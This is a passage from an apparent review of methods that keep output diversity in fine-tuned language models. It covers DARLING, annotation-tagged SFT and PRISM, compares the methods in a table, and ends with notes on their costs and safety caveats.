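| with DARLING | 80.4% | 1531 | 4.26 |

*AlpacaEval is a general test of instruction following. Judge models scored the first two measures.*

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and variety, so the two did not have to conflict here. The researchers suggest that rewarding variety led the model to explore more and find better responses. The variety result probably overstates the improvement, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the NoveltyBench classifier used for the last column. However, the variety of wording also rose.

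One of the paper's examples shows a problem that these scores don't measure. A user asks for a single online store for leather wallets and asks the model to leave out its reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" four times. After DARLING, it names three different stores in four replies, but each reply includes several sentences of unwanted justification.

The reward could also favour wrong answers to factual questions. Suppose six of eight responses give the same right answer with a quality score of 0.9, and another gives a unique wrong answer that the reward model scores at 0.3. Each right answer differs from two of the other seven responses, so its reward is about 0.26, while the wrong answer differs from all seven and gets 0.30. The benchmarks in the table mostly test writing and general helpfulness, so they wouldn't reveal this problem.

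When a program checks the answers, DARLING gives a wrong answer zero reward, however unusual it is. Li and colleagues report that on competition mathematics, DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k over GRPO for Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The method seems to have preserved a wider range of successful attempts in these experiments.

### Changing the training data

A controlled experiment in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* supports the advice from Karouzos and colleagues to vary the sources of SFT data. The researchers fine-tuned a 2.5-billion-parameter model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, with each set split equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when its training data covered fewer, and the same pattern held when they varied the number of personas. More data of the same kind doesn't help. In another test, adding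 SFT examples lowered diversity further because the model matched a narrow source more closely.

Varied data can be hard to get, so the same researchers developed a way to train a model on a narrow source without it copying the source's choice of subjects. A language model labels each pretraining passage with short tags for features such as topic, location and people, and the new model learns to predict the tags before the text. During SFT, the example responses are also tagged, but the tags don't count towards the loss. The model therefore learns to write a good response for given tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model might first write "LOCATION: Baghdad", which the user doesn't see, and then set the story there.

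They measured variety as the entropy of labels for features such as genre, location and main character:

| Model size | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The paper highlights the 85 percent figure, the best of the three results. At the same judged quality, the stories were also much more varied than those from ordinary SFT.

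The method lowered test scores only slightly, though by a little more than the paper's averages suggest. At 2.5 billion parameters, the annotated model averaged 62.3 percent on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge, compared with 62.4 percent for ordinary SFT. It did worse on seven of the nine, usually by about a point, but an 8-point gain on one test offset most of these losses in the average. The tags replaced some of the pretraining text, so the model may have learned slightly less.

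A bigger obstacle is that the tags must be present from the start of training. Adding them only during SFT left diversity close to that of ordinary SFT, so the method can't repair existing models. The experiments also used only small models and stopped at SFT. Nobody knows whether the diversity would survive preference training or RLVR, which could reward some tags over others.

*PRISM* (2026) also prepares a model before reinforcement learning by training a control that steers it towards different kinds of output. The paper reports that this preserved diversity during later training on mathematics and code, and avoided the collapse that followed a standard SFT starting point.

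### Comparing the methods

| Method | Access needed | Diversity recovered | Evidence | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Sampling settings | A little, along with errors | Llama 3.1 8B and small SFT models | Large loss of quality |
| Verbalized sampling | Prompt only | Meaning, and range of valid answers | Many large models, with human ratings | More computation; lower quality in weaker models |
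| MARA | Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Wording, and balance between fixed answers | Qwen models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters | None in reward |
| Inverse probability scaling | Reinforcement learning and identifiable outcomes | Different correct answers | Puzzles and molecules | Results vary with group size |
| DivPO | Preference training and a reward model | Wording and character details | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 7% lower quality than DPO on full stories |
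| DARLING | Reinforcement learning, a reward model and a classifier | Meaning, and range of correct attempts | Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B and 14B | None in benchmark scores; unwanted explanations in one example |
| More varied SFT data | Fine-tuning data | Topics and personas | One controlled study at 2.5 billion parameters | Not measured |
| Annotations | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | Meaning | Models with 0.6 to 2.5 billion parameters | About a point on most tests |

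The sizes of the gains aren't comparable across rows because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, except for DARLING and DivPO, since Li and colleagues trained the same 8B model with each. Other methods that preserve some spread include averaging a tuned model's weights with its base model's, capping the margin in DPO, restraining a few tokens with Clip-Cov or clip-higher, and replacing instruction tuning with Spectrum Tuning.

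Researchers have measured how these methods affect quality much more often than how they affect safety. Mixing a base model back into a tuned one restored toxic output along with variety, and other methods could do the same. Sinha and colleagues warn that preserving diversity can also preserve harmful outputs if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. For drug discovery, they recommend adding toxicity filters, because a wider search for effective molecules can also find more dangerous ones.
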